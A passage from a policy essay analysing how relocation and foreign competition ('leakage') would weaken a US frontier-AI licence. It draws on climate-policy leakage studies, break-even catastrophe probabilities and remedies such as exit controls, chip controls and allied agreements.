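The delay could also bring benefits that the formula leaves out, if researchers used the time to make models safer or governments used it to prepare defences. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint can help significantly, but acknowledges that trade-offs could outweigh the benefits of particular proposals. One trade-off is that chips and training methods keep improving during a pause, so a developer might make much of the delayed progress soon after restarting.

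### What the earlier cases suggest about relocation

Earlier restrictions give a wide range of values for m, and the values depend heavily on what people could still do at home.

| Restriction | Rough value of m | Main difficulty with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US stem-cell funding limits | Close to 0 | Scientists could continue at home with private or state money |
| US requirements for first human drug trials | About 0.1 | Applications fell by a tenth, but relocation may explain more or less than that |
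| US warning about token sales | Unknown | Records show where issuers registered, not where they worked |
| China's Bitcoin mining ban | Up to about 0.5 | Some missing machines had stopped for good, and others were hidden |
| US rules on recombinant DNA and embryos | Close to 0 for the whole field | A few teams moved particular experiments |

A frontier AI developer that wanted to move everything abroad would be less mobile than a drug company planning a small trial, and far less mobile than a Bitcoin miner, so the mild case's value of 0.05 for m is plausible for a licence that applies to American companies wherever they train. For a licence that covers only data centres in the United States, m could be much larger. m should measure the share of risk that moves rather than the share of chips, because a developer that sent a tenth of its computing to Norway might be sending its most dangerous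 training run.

The value of k depends on the activity, so we can't take its value for AI from any of these cases. For critics of stem-cell research, destroying an embryo was equally wrong in any country, so k was 1. For a drug trial, k depends on how well the foreign clinic protects volunteers, and for Bitcoin mining it depends on whether the local power station burns coal. For AI, it would depend on what inspectors in the new country could demand and whether the developer could build equally capable models there.

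A host government may be lenient. Lancieri and colleagues describe how companies can share the gains from moving with the country that receives them, which encourages it to keep its rules light. Their example is Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports while other EU countries bore some of the costs of low taxes and light regulation. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar terms. A country that had just attracted a frontier AI developer would have the same incentive to regulate lightly.

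The earlier cases are also a poor guide to d, because nothing in AI matches the automatic reward that the Bitcoin network gave the remaining miners. Even the sign of d is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones by leaving them less to distil or steal. Lawfare similarly notes that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, overtook Google by using the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, which Google had published in 2017.

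If d were −0.05 in the mild case, leakage would be −7.5%, and the licence would cut world risk by 32% instead of the intended 30%. But a licence that added some safety tests without causing delays would have little effect of this kind.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a reason to think d is at least small. It describes China's strategy as "fast follow" and says the country is very far behind in making chips. mtslive proposes what may be a source of better evidence, measuring what proportion of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. The same essay concedes that its case for acting alone is speculation without much empirical basis.

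### Leakage in climate policy

Economists have studied leakage most thoroughly in climate policy. When one country makes its factories pay for carbon emissions, emissions may rise elsewhere. Researchers can measure this leakage by counting tonnes, since a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

They define leakage slightly differently, as the rise in foreign emissions divided by the total fall in domestic emissions, including the part caused by factories leaving. By that definition, leakage is 23% in the mild AI case (10 extra units abroad for 43 fewer at home) and 112% in the severe one.

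Estimates of carbon leakage in economic models are mostly well below 100%. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes in which firms trade a limited number of emission permits. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Branger and Quirion's earlier review of 310 estimates found a typical range of 5% to 25% and an average of 14% for policies without a charge on imports.

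Estimates based on observed trade are often lower. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) examined 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. Median leakage was about 3%, but a few badly affected industries and countries raised the average to 14%. The OECD paper *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* calculated that leakage through trade offset around 13% of domestic cuts in cement and steel emissions.

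Leakage can be much higher in small countries. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimated that a national carbon tax in Denmark would have a leakage rate of about 70%, because of how the tax would interact with EU climate policies. Hemmerlé and colleagues also found higher leakage in small open economies. A British or Canadian AI licence would probably leak more than an American one, because British or Canadian developers could move to a much larger market with more chips.

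In the observed data that Chen and colleagues reviewed, permit schemes had no statistically significant effect on international trade, but they did affect investment. Firms covered by the schemes were more likely to set up subsidiaries outside them, especially in industries that need little capital and can move easily. A government that wanted early warning of leakage from an AI licence should therefore watch where developers put new data centres, even if no existing ones close.

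In the modelling studies, the relationship between carbon prices and leakage was slightly negative and close to zero, but China's trial schemes shifted some investment even at an average price of only about $5 a tonne. These findings are mild evidence against the assumption that a stricter AI licence must drive away more work, although a firm can always pay a carbon price and continue, whereas a licensing body can refuse permission.

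The observed figures may also be low because the EU gave many vulnerable industries free permits during the years that most studies cover. The firms with the best reasons to leave therefore faced little extra cost. Generous exemptions from an AI licence could keep m low in the same way, while reducing e.

### How likely a catastrophe would have to be

Leakage makes a licence harder to justify, because the country pays the same cost for a smaller benefit. Let C be the cost of the licence, L the loss from an AI catastrophe, and p the probability of one during the period if there is no licence. The licence is worth its cost if p × L × (cut in world risk) is greater than C. The lowest probability that justifies it is therefore:

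p = C ÷ [L × s × e × (1 − leakage)]

Leakage raises the minimum probability of catastrophe that justifies the licence by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − leakage). In the mild case, with leakage of 17.5%, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.825, or 1.21. Suppose the licence costs $50 billion in total and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The licence is then worth having if the probability of catastrophe is at least 0.17% without leakage, or at least 0.20% in the mild case.

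| Leakage | Factor by which the required probability rises |
|---|---|
| 17.5% (mild case) | 1.21 |
| 27% (average of climate models) | 1.37 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 70% (Denmark) | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 100% or more | No probability is high enough |

People's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of ten or more, so a factor of 1.21 will rarely change anyone's mind about a licence. Leakage should change whether someone supports a licence only when it is close to 100% or when the case for the licence was already marginal.

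The cost C may change, though. If developers leave, the country also loses tax revenue, jobs and some influence over the technology. Someone who holds the rivals view would add the harm of helping a hostile government catch up. These losses could be large even if the licence still made the world safer. But C should be lower if the licence prevents smaller accidents as well as catastrophes.

### Measures that reduce leakage

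The main remedies change different terms in the formula. The table shows how each would change the severe case if it worked as well as possible, except that the last row assumes an agreement among allies that leaves out other rivals.

| Measure | Terms that change | Change in world risk | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +5% | 117.5% |
| Exit controls prevent all relocation | m = 0 | −15% | 50% |
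| A market access condition binds every developer that relocates | k = 0.6 | −15% | 50% |
| Chip controls prevent all foreign substitution | d = 0 | −10% | 67.5% |
| All relocated work goes to allies with the same licence, and half of the foreign substitution disappears | k = 0.6, d = 0.1 | −22.5% | 25% |

#### Exit controls

Exit controls lower m but do not affect foreign rivals. They would help a lot in the severe case but little in the mild one, where foreign substitution accounts for 12.5 of the 17.5 points of leakage. Anyone who accepts the lock-in view already expects m to be low, and so has more reason to worry about d than to want new exit controls.

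Cloud companies could help to enforce such controls. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that data centre owners keep records of large customers, check what those customers are doing, and refuse service to unlicensed developers. Billing records and basic data on hardware use probably show whether a customer is training a frontier model and how much computing power it has used, but they do not show what data the model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test.

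The CLOUD Act of 2018 is a precedent for applying American law to American companies' operations abroad. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, the Act required American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they kept it, as Lancieri and colleagues recount.

Strict exit controls could also lead founders to start their companies elsewhere, as China's block on the Manus sale may do. Those companies would not be counted in m, but their absence would gradually lower s and so reduce the amount of risk the licence could cover.

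#### Market access conditions

A market access condition lowers k. If a developer that moved abroad complied fully, its work would be 40% less dangerous than unlicensed work at home, so k would be 0.6. Relocation would then cause no leakage, which is why a perfect market access condition gives the same result in the table as a perfect exit control.

The condition could also reduce risk from developers that have always been foreign, which account for the remaining quarter of world risk. If a third of that risk came from companies selling to Americans, and the condition made their work 40% less dangerous, the reduction would equal about 4% of the original American risk. That would offset most of the foreign substitution in the mild case.

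In practice k would stay well above 0.6, since the condition does little about models that developers use only internally or publish for anyone to download. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the same problem with AI taxes. A tax on data centres gives companies a reason to train and run models in another state or country. A tax on the use of AI services is harder to escape by moving, because the customers stay where they are, but it misses the training done before anyone uses the model. Faivre and Cen suggest that several taxes may be necessary. The same reasoning favours separate licences for training and release, as in Smith's proposal.

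Climate policy gives some idea of how far such measures fall short. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a charge on the carbon in imports lowered modelled leakage by only about 8 percentage points. A legal challenge could also limit a condition on how a developer trained its model. Lancieri and colleagues note that it is still unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

#### Chip controls

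Chip controls mainly lower d by making it harder for foreign developers to turn new customers and investment into better models. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that America's lead in computing power is its main advantage and that the country should not make it easier for China's government to catch up. In the severe case, leakage would still be 67.5% even if chip controls prevented all foreign substitution, because nearly a third of American work would have moved to more dangerous places.

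#### Agreements with other countries

An agreement can lower m, k and d together. It also reduces the partner countries' existing contribution to risk, which the table leaves out.

In Chen and colleagues' review of climate models, leakage fell by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. The choice of partners can matter more than their number. One study they cite found that leakage from lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

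Germany, Japan and France have only marginal shares of AI computing power in Epoch AI's data, so an agreement with them would remove little existing risk. Its main value would be to close them off as destinations for relocation. Heim and colleagues think the success of their scheme depends on several countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. An agreement that included China would reduce d much more, but would be harder to reach and to check.

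Several plans already exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how control over computing power could support four arrangements: national rules, a treaty modelled on nuclear inspection, a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and an American-led partnership of allies and companies. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go furthest, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. They make verification central because the parties would not trust each other.

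Lancieri and colleagues doubt that broad harmonisation will happen, because governments see AI as too important to let others set the rules. They think harmonisation is more likely within smaller groups of countries with similar interests, perhaps including the United States and Europe. AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic rules and then trying to extend them internationally. If that happened, leakage would be highest in the first years of a licence, before other countries joined.

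### Risks that do not add up, and other limits

The formula assumes that the world's risk is the sum of each developer's risk. This works well when each accident is unlikely. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, and a licence cuts the chance to 0.6% for seven of them. The probability of at least one accident falls from 9.6% to 7.0%, a cut of 27%. The formula gives almost the same answer (0.7 × 0.4 = 28%).

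It fails when each developer is likely to cause the harm and a single developer is enough to cause it. If each of the ten has a 30% chance of publishing a model that would let terrorists make a pathogen, and the licence cuts that to 18% for the same seven, the probability that at least one of the ten publishes such a model falls only from 97% to 91%. That is a cut of about 6%, even with zero leakage.

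A licence that slowed American companies might also change how much risk foreign rivals take. They might become more careful because they felt less pressure to hurry, or more reckless because they saw a chance to take the lead. Any such change is included in d, but a single number cannot represent a race in which each side keeps reacting to the other.

The five quantities can also change and depend on one another. The developers most likely to leave may be those with the worst safety practices, in which case the remaining work would already be safer and the licence would have less risk to remove. The American share of risk could change substantially within a few years as other countries build data centres. The estimate of e also has to include developers who stay and secretly break the rules. If a fifth of the licensed work escaped inspection, e would fall from 0.4 to 0.32, and leakage in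 the mild case would rise from 17.5% to about 21%.
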